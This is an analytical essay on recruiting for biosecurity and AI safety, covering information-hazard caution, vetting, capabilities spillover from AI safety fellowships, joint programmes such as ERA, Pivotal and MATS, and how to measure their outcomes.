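Caution also complicates funders' search for people with "agency", who act without waiting for permission. 80,000 Hours' 2020 report put discretion first among the traits that suit someone to biosecurity work, and described the field's ideal norm as basically the opposite of "move fast and break things". Bakerlee and Alexanian try to reconcile agency and discretion with the advice "Be an agent, not a unilateralist". For a mask project, that might mean ordering samples without asking anyone, but checking with colleagues before publishing an account of the attack the masks are meant to stop.

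### Open recruitment for defensive work

By 2026 the main funder, Coefficient Giving, had settled on a compromise. Abbey wrote that it wanted to "broadly encourage" people to work on the four pillars, because these defences have less potential for misuse. Red teaming, or adversarial testing, called for more caution because it might involve information hazards. Anyone who wanted to do such work, or encourage others to, could check with the funder's biosecurity team first.

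The 2020 report had already made this distinction. It called faster countermeasures and better surveillance fairly safe subjects, and said that some red teaming was plausibly better not done at all. The funder now recruits differently, publishing targets, budgets and job descriptions for defensive work, so an engineer can judge a project without hearing any secrets. In the invented example above, hiring 75 people who work only on masks and never learn the secret leaves the chance of a leak at 40%.

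In the replies to Abbey's post, the organiser of an introductory biosecurity course reported nearly 40 applications to run local versions, with three weeks still to go. This shows interest in teaching the subject, but not that secrecy had been holding the applicants back.

Defensive projects can still raise awkward questions about threats. Nadia gave the example of stockpiling powered respirators for 1% of the world's population (80 million people), which would cost $40 billion at $500 each. She argued that nobody could justify such spending without a detailed account of the danger. Another reader replied that the risk of natural pandemics easily justifies stockpiling basic equipment, and that the risk of laboratory accidents probably justifies developing better equipment.

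Even at about $50 each, 80 million of the simpler reusable masks that Snyder-Beattie favours would cost $4 billion, a tenth as much. A recruiter or lobbyist needs to reveal less about the worst case to justify a cheaper defence.

Defence and threat research also overlap in places. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that some vaccine technologies could be misused, and they advise caution even when exploring defences. Open recruitment is therefore easiest to justify for work on masks and buildings, and needs more thought for medical countermeasures.

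The most cautious of the anonymous experts feared that drawing attention to biological threats could inspire attackers, and wanted the field to recruit more experts without becoming a mass movement. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, by contrast, encourages students to start campus groups and write in college newspapers about neglected topics such as mirror bacteria. Another of the experts thought that exciting, exotic stories attract dangerous people, and that an honest account of how slow, expensive and difficult biological weapons are to make would put them off. If so, a student article about building shelters is a safer way to recruit than one about the end of the world.

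### Vetting people for threat research

Abbey's arrangement is looser than vetting, because she invites people to check in but describes no test they have to pass. The funder is still the gatekeeper, which was one of Nadia's complaints, but for a smaller part of the field.

Personal acquaintance is the easiest way to judge discretion, but it favours people already in the network. A government security clearance depends less on whom a candidate knows in the field, but it excludes many foreigners. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) advises that any laboratory work on a suspected weakness should probably be left to professional threat assessors working within a robust classification system. Few newcomers could meet that standard, so the advice implies that most should not attempt such work.

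Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage small groups of trusted friends from red teaming, partly because trustworthiness is so hard to check. Even official vetting sometimes fails, and one of their examples is Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow. So it makes sense to limit what each person learns, however well they did in an interview.

Nadia suggested ways to help people who have no contacts, including a clearer manual, a trusted person whom newcomers could text with questions, and a secure online forum with controlled membership. Even someone working on masks would benefit from having a person to ask, because they may come across a dangerous idea by accident. The forum would need to vet applicants, but one published admission rule would be fairer than private introductions.

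### When AI safety training feeds AI development

AI safety can explain most of its worries in public, but its recruiting can also supply people for capabilities work, which makes AI models more powerful. A course that teaches someone to train and study models also prepares them for capabilities jobs, and public warnings that AI will be immensely powerful may attract people who want to build it.

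In 2026, readers argued about this in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, in which a Coefficient Giving staff member urged more people to go into field-building. One commenter thought it plausible, though not obvious, that past efforts had done serious harm on balance, but expected future efforts to affect AI progress much less because AI already attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

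The most detailed published figures come from MATS, the AI safety research fellowship. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About half were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

A correction to the survey report lists three such alumni, two of whom answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, although one of them also worked on alignment. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which shows how unclear the category is.

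The alumni who didn't reply matter more. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom roughly 85 didn't answer. If 10% of those 85 were working on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

Later figures suggest that the share may be higher than 1.4%. In the 2026 discussion, someone at MATS said that its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, which means that about 11% of the alumni in these two kinds of job work on capabilities. MATS told applicants for its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. The other 20% is only a rough upper limit for capabilities work, since it presumably includes people in academia and unrelated jobs. A 2025 survey with 123 respondents recorded whether alumni worked at leading AI companies but didn't separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs. MATS also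 warns that the survey over-represents engaged and successful alumni.

A reasonable guess is therefore that between 1% and 11% of MATS alumni go into capabilities work. The share may differ for other programmes. After a researcher reviewed more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, one reader said the biggest unanswered question was how many of those people were working on capabilities.

Defenders of fellowships say it would be acceptable for a much larger share of fellows to join capabilities teams. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, because the safety field is smaller and grows proportionally more. But the ratio is the right measure only if safety research can keep up with faster AI progress. One critic also argued that work on making today's models behave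 well can speed up AI development, so counting job titles may miss much of the effect. However, some of the trainees who join capabilities teams would have done so without any safety training.

### Why the two risks need different screening

Whether AI safety training does harm depends mostly on the average effect of its graduates. If eight do useful safety work and one joins a capabilities team, the programme still does good overall as long as that one person does less harm than the other eight do good. That person may also return to safety work later. Threat research in biology can't be judged by its average effect in the same way, because one disclosure may outweigh years of careful work by everyone else and can't be undone.

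Screening is also useful at a different time in each field. An AI safety fellow may be sincere at the interview and still accept a very highly paid capabilities job at an AI company two years later. Background checks won't predict that. Programmes would learn more by asking every graduate what work they do. They could then publish the answers and change their teaching or selection if too many graduates join capabilities teams. In biological threat research, following up with graduates is too late, so checks have to happen before anyone gains access to dangerous information.

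Recruiting for AIxBio needs both kinds of screening. Bakerlee and Alexanian thought the published tests of AI models for biological misuse, as of March 2024, had been fairly responsible, partly because the results could lead developers to improve their safeguards. The specialists who write such tests need to be discreet with dangerous information. An engineer who runs the tests may never need to see that information, but could use the experience to get a job building more capable models.

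## What joint recruitment programmes have done

Most of the programmes that recruit for both fields began in AI safety and added biosecurity later. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, taught its first AI safety course to 400 people in 2022 and expanded to biosecurity a year later. Several organisers of AI safety research fellowships have since added biology, including ERA in Cambridge, Pivotal in London, MATS in Berkeley and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) in Massachusetts.

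Nearly all of these biosecurity fellowships are less than a year old. Their organisers have published details of stipends and deadlines, but very little about what participants did afterwards.

### The main routes

An introductory course is an inexpensive way to find out whether someone is interested. BlueDot's biosecurity course takes about 30 hours, and Tessa and Anemone (2026) report in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* that people can finish it in six days or over six weeks. Participants pay what they want, according to *Biosecurity course*, a listing on the effective altruism opportunities board, and strong final proposals can win $10,000 to $50,000. The course also serves as a trial, because BlueDot sees a person's proposal before funding them.

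BlueDot Impact trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and over 10,000 people have now taken its courses. BlueDot doesn't say how many of them studied biosecurity. It names some of its alumni's employers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but doesn't say how many alumni work there or whether they had those jobs before the course.

Volunteers can also teach biosecurity. *Run a local version of the Introduction to Biosecurity* (2026) offers them a four-week course to run, and help afterwards if they want to keep a group going. BlueDot Impact ran the *AI x Bio Hackathon* with Apart Research and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. The hackathon required no biosecurity experience, and its prizes included a fast track into CBAI's fellowship.

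A research fellowship lasts two or three months and provides a mentor, a project and usually a stipend. The table compares four fellowships in biosecurity with two in AI safety.

| Fellowship | Length and start | Places | Support for each fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, AI and biosecurity (first round) | 8 weeks from 26 January 2026 | Not published | £5,250, housing and travel |
| ERA, AI and biosecurity (second round) | 10 weeks from 6 July 2026 | Not published | Stipend and housing |
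| Pivotal, biodefence | 9 weeks from 3 August 2026 | At least 20 | £6,000–8,000, travel and help with housing |
| MATS, biosecurity track | 10 weeks from 28 September 2026 | Not published | $5,000 a month, housing, and $8,000 a month for computing |
| CBAI, AI safety | About 10 weeks from 2 February 2026 | Up to 15 | Paid, amount not given |
| ERA, AI safety and governance | 10 weeks from 18 January 2027 | 30–35 | £10,000 and travel |

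EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026) gives the dates for ERA's second round, and ERA's *About the Fellowship* gives the terms for its AI fellows. The AI fellows' stipend looks much larger, but the biosecurity fellows also got free accommodation. SPAR, run by the organisation Kairos, is part-time, so people can do it alongside a job or degree.

None of these organisers seems to have published the number of applicants for its biosecurity places. Some older, dedicated biosecurity programmes publish more. Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, now in its thirteenth year, has more than 330 alumni, according to the Center for Health Security. The United Nations' youth fellowship accepted 20 people in 2025 from more than 2,400 applications, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. That acceptance rate is under 1%, but people can apply to an online programme without committing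 to a career change.

Placement programmes pay people to work inside a government office or a think tank. Horizon's is among the most integrated, because it recruits for AI and biotechnology under the same rules. The Federation of American Scientists' policy fellowship also covers both subjects. *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces one cohort whose members work on topics including biosecurity protections and the testing of AI models for government use. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advertised in summer 2026 for a *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager* at £70,000 to £75,000. Interviews ran into September, so the manager has had little time to produce results.

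Career-transition grants go to individuals, who don't have to wait for a cohort to start. Coefficient Giving runs a fund of this kind, and BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million to people who are changing careers or starting projects. BlueDot doesn't break down the total between AI and biosecurity. A grant suits a mechanical engineer who already knows which project to join and needs three months' income to make the move, but it is less useful to someone who needs a mentor.

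*Announcing the Oxford Biosecurity Group Talent Database* (Lin BL, 2026) invited people who want to run projects or start organisations to apply. The group reviews applications in batches and gives members access to its Slack and networking events. It hasn't said how many members have found a project or co-founder through the database.

In its announcement, Pivotal instead offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant, so filling all 20 places through referrals would cost $20,000. *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* includes a request for recommendations but offers no payment. ERA has found that people are much more likely to apply if someone suggests it, even when they already know about the programme.

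### The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub

The best-documented case is a small hub in Cambridge, England, and almost everything known about it comes from its co-founder Grace Braithwaite. She had been a doctor in Britain's National Health Service before taking an operations job at Meridian, a Cambridge organisation whose office the hub now uses. She and Sandy Hickson, then a genetics PhD student, founded the hub in November 2023 and ran it part-time for two years. According to Braithwaite, their reading group and talks doubled the regular membership, and their biggest event was a one-day symposium in autumn 2024.

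Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Biosecurity Hub Biosecurity Course and Club Events* (2024) records a grant of only £27,363 in November 2024 for an introductory course and general events, after some support in March. Braithwaite became the first full-time organiser in November 2025, a role that costs much more.

Braithwaite's update covers the next six months. The hub worked with ERA, which had run AI fellowships for about five years, to add a stream on AI and biology to ERA's winter programme. It also helped SPAR add a biosecurity stream. In March 2026 it held a symposium for more than 90 people at the Cambridge Union, timed for the last week of the ERA fellowship so that fellows could present posters. Of those who gave feedback, 92% found the day valuable and 89% had made at least one useful connection, though Braithwaite doesn't say how many people responded. She writes that around half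 of one fellowship cohort already had biosecurity jobs.

She also spent much of her time introducing people to each other and giving career advice. She co-leads a monthly call for people in Europe who work on pandemic preparedness, and the hub has brought organisers from several countries together to share resources. At least four people now work on biosecurity from Meridian every day.

That is a lot for one employee in six months, but some of it must have started before November. Applications for the ERA fellowship closed on 5 November 2025, so the partners must have agreed on it while Braithwaite was still part-time. The full-time post more plausibly explains the symposium, the calls and the help for other organisers.

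Braithwaite thinks the hub's success depends on an invitation-only Monday working group that began long before the hub did. She had only just heard of biosecurity when she joined the group, and she credits it with her decision to leave medicine. Richard Moulange, whom Wiblin interviewed about AI and biology in January 2026, was already a member. Organisers elsewhere will find the reading group and the symposium easier to copy than the trust that people already in the field have built over several years.

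She says she was probably the first person to move into full-time biosecurity because of the Cambridge hub, and that others have followed, though she doesn't say how many.

### What "half are in biosecurity jobs" can mean

The ERA fellowship ended on 20 March 2026, and Braithwaite was writing before 11 May, so about half of the fellows had biosecurity jobs within eight weeks. Hiring often takes longer than that, and some fellows may have had an offer, or a job to go back to, before the fellowship ended.

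The cohort was probably small, too. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each stream of its AI fellowship typically has 8 to 12 fellows. If the biosecurity stream was about the same size, half of it was four to six people.

The number of fellows working in biosecurity after the fellowship can overstate how many people it added to the field. In an imaginary cohort of ten, five have biosecurity jobs two months later. One was on leave from a biosecurity post and returned to it. Two had strong applications in progress and would have been working in the field by then anyway. The other two owe their jobs to the fellowship, but the runner-up for one of those jobs then gave up on biosecurity, so the field has gained one person.

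Other assumptions fit the same headline equally well.

| | Hopeful | Middling | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows in biosecurity jobs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Already had the job | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Would have got one anyway | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Displaced someone who left the field | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| People added to the field | 3 | 1 | 0 |

We can't tell from Braithwaite's figure which column is closest to the truth. ERA sought PhD students, people from neighbouring professions and early-career researchers, and these groups would probably have done different things without it. A machine-learning engineer who had never thought about pandemics is much more likely to belong in the "added" row than a biosecurity PhD student who was about to look for work.

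Displacement matters most where supervisors are scarce. If a laboratory can take only one new person, a fellow who gets the place displaces the next-best applicant, and the gain is only how much more the fellow contributes than that applicant would have.

The job count can also miss benefits. It leaves out a PhD student who returns to the laboratory and changes their thesis topic, and someone who joins the field two years later. A programme might help a fellow get a job a year sooner or do it better. It can also help fellows find out within eight weeks that the work doesn't suit them.

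Fellowship placements can be miscounted as jobs. Tessa and Anemone list eight new members of Active Site, an organisation that studies AI in synthetic biology. Two of them are CBAI fellows, who may leave when the programme ends.

Organisers could learn much more by following the people they narrowly turned down. ERA already interviews candidates, so a year later it could ask both fellows and unsuccessful finalists what they do now, what they did before, and who else was considered for their current job. Finalists who miss out are probably a little weaker than those who get in, so the comparison would make the programme look more effective than it is. Drawing lots among candidates who seem equally good would remove that problem.

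One cohort would still be too small for a reliable comparison. If five of ten fellows and three of ten finalists had biosecurity jobs, luck alone would give the fellows a lead at least that large about one time in three. Organisers would need about 90 people in each group to reliably detect a real difference between 50% and 30%. No single biosecurity fellowship will have that many soon, but several could ask the same questions and pool the answers.

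### The comparison with MATS

AI safety has better outcome data, mainly because its programmes are older. In May 2026, MATS (2026) reported that it had 527 alumni and that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. A tenth had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. More recently, MATS reported that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

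The 80% for MATS and Braithwaite's half for ERA do not show that MATS works better, because the MATS alumni had had well over a year to find work and the ERA fellows less than eight weeks. MATS also counts people "working in" the field, which may include independent research on a grant as well as employment. In its 2024 survey, 29% of the alumni who replied were doing alignment research independently.

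The long delay makes the MATS figure more useful. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, roughly 80% of those who apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months get one. Someone on an extension is still receiving a MATS stipend, so it would be premature to count them as a success. The May figure largely avoids this problem because it leaves out everyone who graduated after 2024.

The fall from 80% to 75% may come from adding the 2025 graduates. If they make up a third of the larger group and 80% of the older alumni still work in the field, then about 65% of the 2025 graduates do. They may need more time, or they may be entering a more crowded market. MATS hasn't published the figures for each year that would help distinguish these explanations.

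The MATS figures have the same basic weakness as ERA's, since neither programme reports what similar people did without the fellowship. MATS accepts about one applicant in 20, and those it accepts might well have found AI safety work on their own. The statistic about founders is perhaps more impressive than the one about jobs, because a start-up can employ people the field had no room for. But ambitious people may apply to MATS because they already plan to found an organisation.

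### Results from summer and autumn 2026

Four biosecurity fellowships were due to run in the second half of 2026. ERA's second round should have finished in mid-September and Pivotal's on 2 October. CBAI planned to open applications in July for an autumn cohort, and MATS's first biosecurity track ended on 4 December. None of the four seems to have published employment results yet.

It is far too soon to judge MATS, and it may be too soon to judge Pivotal. Pivotal offered up to two more months of funding for strong projects, so some of its fellows could have been on an extension until the start of December. In its previous AI safety cohort, about 90% of extension applications succeeded. A job count in October would have included many fellows who did not yet have to look for work. Late 2027 would be a better time to judge, if the organisers record now what each fellow was doing before the programme.

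MATS has kept biosecurity among its seven tracks for the round that starts in January 2027. ERA's AI fellowship for that winter has three streams, none of them on biology. ERA's biosecurity fellowship, which began as an added stream, now has its own website and may be becoming a separate programme.

### A stream in an AI programme, or a programme of its own

Abbey, of Coefficient Giving, welcomed both a dedicated biosecurity programme and a new track in an existing programme. She thought a dedicated programme would build stronger networks and more expertise, and said adding a track would take less work.

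The partnership saved resources because ERA already had desks, research managers and a way to house and feed fellows. The new stream mainly needed mentors and applicants, and the hub knew where to find both. That is probably why it could open applications with only one part-time organiser.

Adding a stream to an existing programme can still mean hiring someone to run it. CBAI already ran an AI safety fellowship when it offered $110,000 to $130,000 for a *Program Lead, AIxBio* to be the founding organiser of its new fellowship. CBAI's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* planned for up to 15 fellows. If the new lead ran two cohorts of that size a year, the salary would come to about $4,000 per fellow. With a single cohort of eight, it would be about $15,000, so adding a small stream can be expensive per fellow.

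A joint programme can also use a selection process that has already been tested, though this is a smaller advantage than it appears. MATS has standard tests of coding and research taste, but only applicants to its empirical AI track take them. Biosecurity applicants answer general questions, sit a 20-minute reasoning test and then go straight to the mentors, who may set tests of their own. MATS knows how to handle thousands of applications, but it is not yet known whether its methods pick out good biosecurity researchers.

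An AI fellowship also has to adopt new practices when it takes on biology. MATS expects biosecurity fellows to take information hazards seriously and to work within rules on publication and disclosure. One of its mentors, who works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, requires fellows to sign an agreement covering confidentiality and pre-publication review.

The most serious drawback of a shared programme is that it pulls biosecurity towards AI. ERA's announcement suggested projects on testing models, governing biological AI tools, mapping AI-driven threats and using AI to design defences, but didn't mention masks or clean buildings. MATS has a stream on physical defences, but most of its biosecurity track concerns computers. This is to be expected, since AI organisations know AI mentors and attract applicants who want to work on AI, but AI-related work is the part of biosecurity that least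 needs help attracting them.

Pivotal has run both joint and separate fellowships. Its early 2025 fellowship recruited for AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity together (Pivotal, 2024). In August 2026 it started a separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, covering all four pillars, plus policy, mirror life and emergency planning. Several mentors came from Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on respirators and clean air. Pivotal wanted engineers, founders and operators as well as researchers, because much of the work isn't research.

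The new programme still relies heavily on AI safety. Fellows work in the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, and Pivotal wrote in its announcement that it expects the model from its AI fellowship to "translate well". The stipends are the same, but Pivotal (2026) offers its AI fellows extensions of up to six months, compared with two months in biodefence. The programme looks like the best compromise so far because it has a biosecurity cohort, biosecurity mentors and an experienced organiser. Its weak point may be the format. Fellows usually spend the nine weeks producing a paper or a policy brief, which is good preparation for a think tank, but someone who hopes to run a respirator stockpile would learn more by negotiating with a supplier.

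More programmes don't necessarily mean more mentoring, because the same specialists mentor on several of them. Sebastian Oehm and Askar Kleefeldt, two scientists at SynX Therapeutics, mentor for both MATS and Pivotal. Evan Fields, a SecureBio researcher who mentors for MATS, warns applicants that one of his projects will probably be under way in a parallel fellowship by the time they arrive. If organisers shared a list of mentors and projects, they could at least avoid offering the same project twice.

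The field also needs only a few such programmes. Twenty fellows equal an eighth of the roughly 160 people in Bakerlee's count, so Pivotal alone could produce more candidates in a year or two than biosecurity employers can hire. For now, a stream in an AI programme makes most sense for AIxBio, where fellows need colleagues from both fields. There is a stronger case for a separate programme in physical defence, preferably one that an experienced organiser runs and that ends with fellows joining a project.

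### What the 2026 funding calls paid for

Coefficient Giving has published what it wanted to fund in 2026, but not which applications succeeded. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) closed on 11 May, with replies due by the end of June. Field-building was one of four main categories. Examples included a programme to match co-founders, a fellowship to bring computational biologists into biosecurity, training on mirror life and a series of investigative articles. The biosecurity team expected to make more than $100 million in grants during the year (Coefficient Giving, 2026), but didn't say how much would go to field-building.

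The July issue of GCBR Organization Updates (2026) lists some of the team's grants: Pivotal's biodefence fellowship, a biosecurity accelerator at Renaissance Philanthropy, general support for ProEquip, money for Blueprint Biosecurity to give out in grants, and research on protecting buildings. It doesn't show whether any of these came from the call. Pivotal's probably didn't, because Pivotal was already advertising stipends before its own deadline on 7 June, while applicants to the call could expect an investigation of one to two months after they heard back.

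Abbey directed organisations that wanted to run biosecurity programmes to her team's separate call for capacity-building. There doesn't seem to be a public list of biosecurity grants from that call either, so we can't tell whether her appeal led to new programmes or mostly supported existing ones.

The accelerator looks for people who will start projects. It takes applicants from anywhere in the world and runs from late October 2026 to February 2027. Renaissance Philanthropy says that alumni of its earlier science cohorts are together raising over $20 million, though it doesn't say how much they would have raised without the programme. A useful test of the biosecurity cohort would be how many of its projects still have a leader and a budget a year later. Coefficient Giving told applicants to its call that it especially wanted people who would measure success by concrete real-world results.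 It could apply the same standard to the recruitment programmes it funds by asking each to report what its rejected finalists went on to do.
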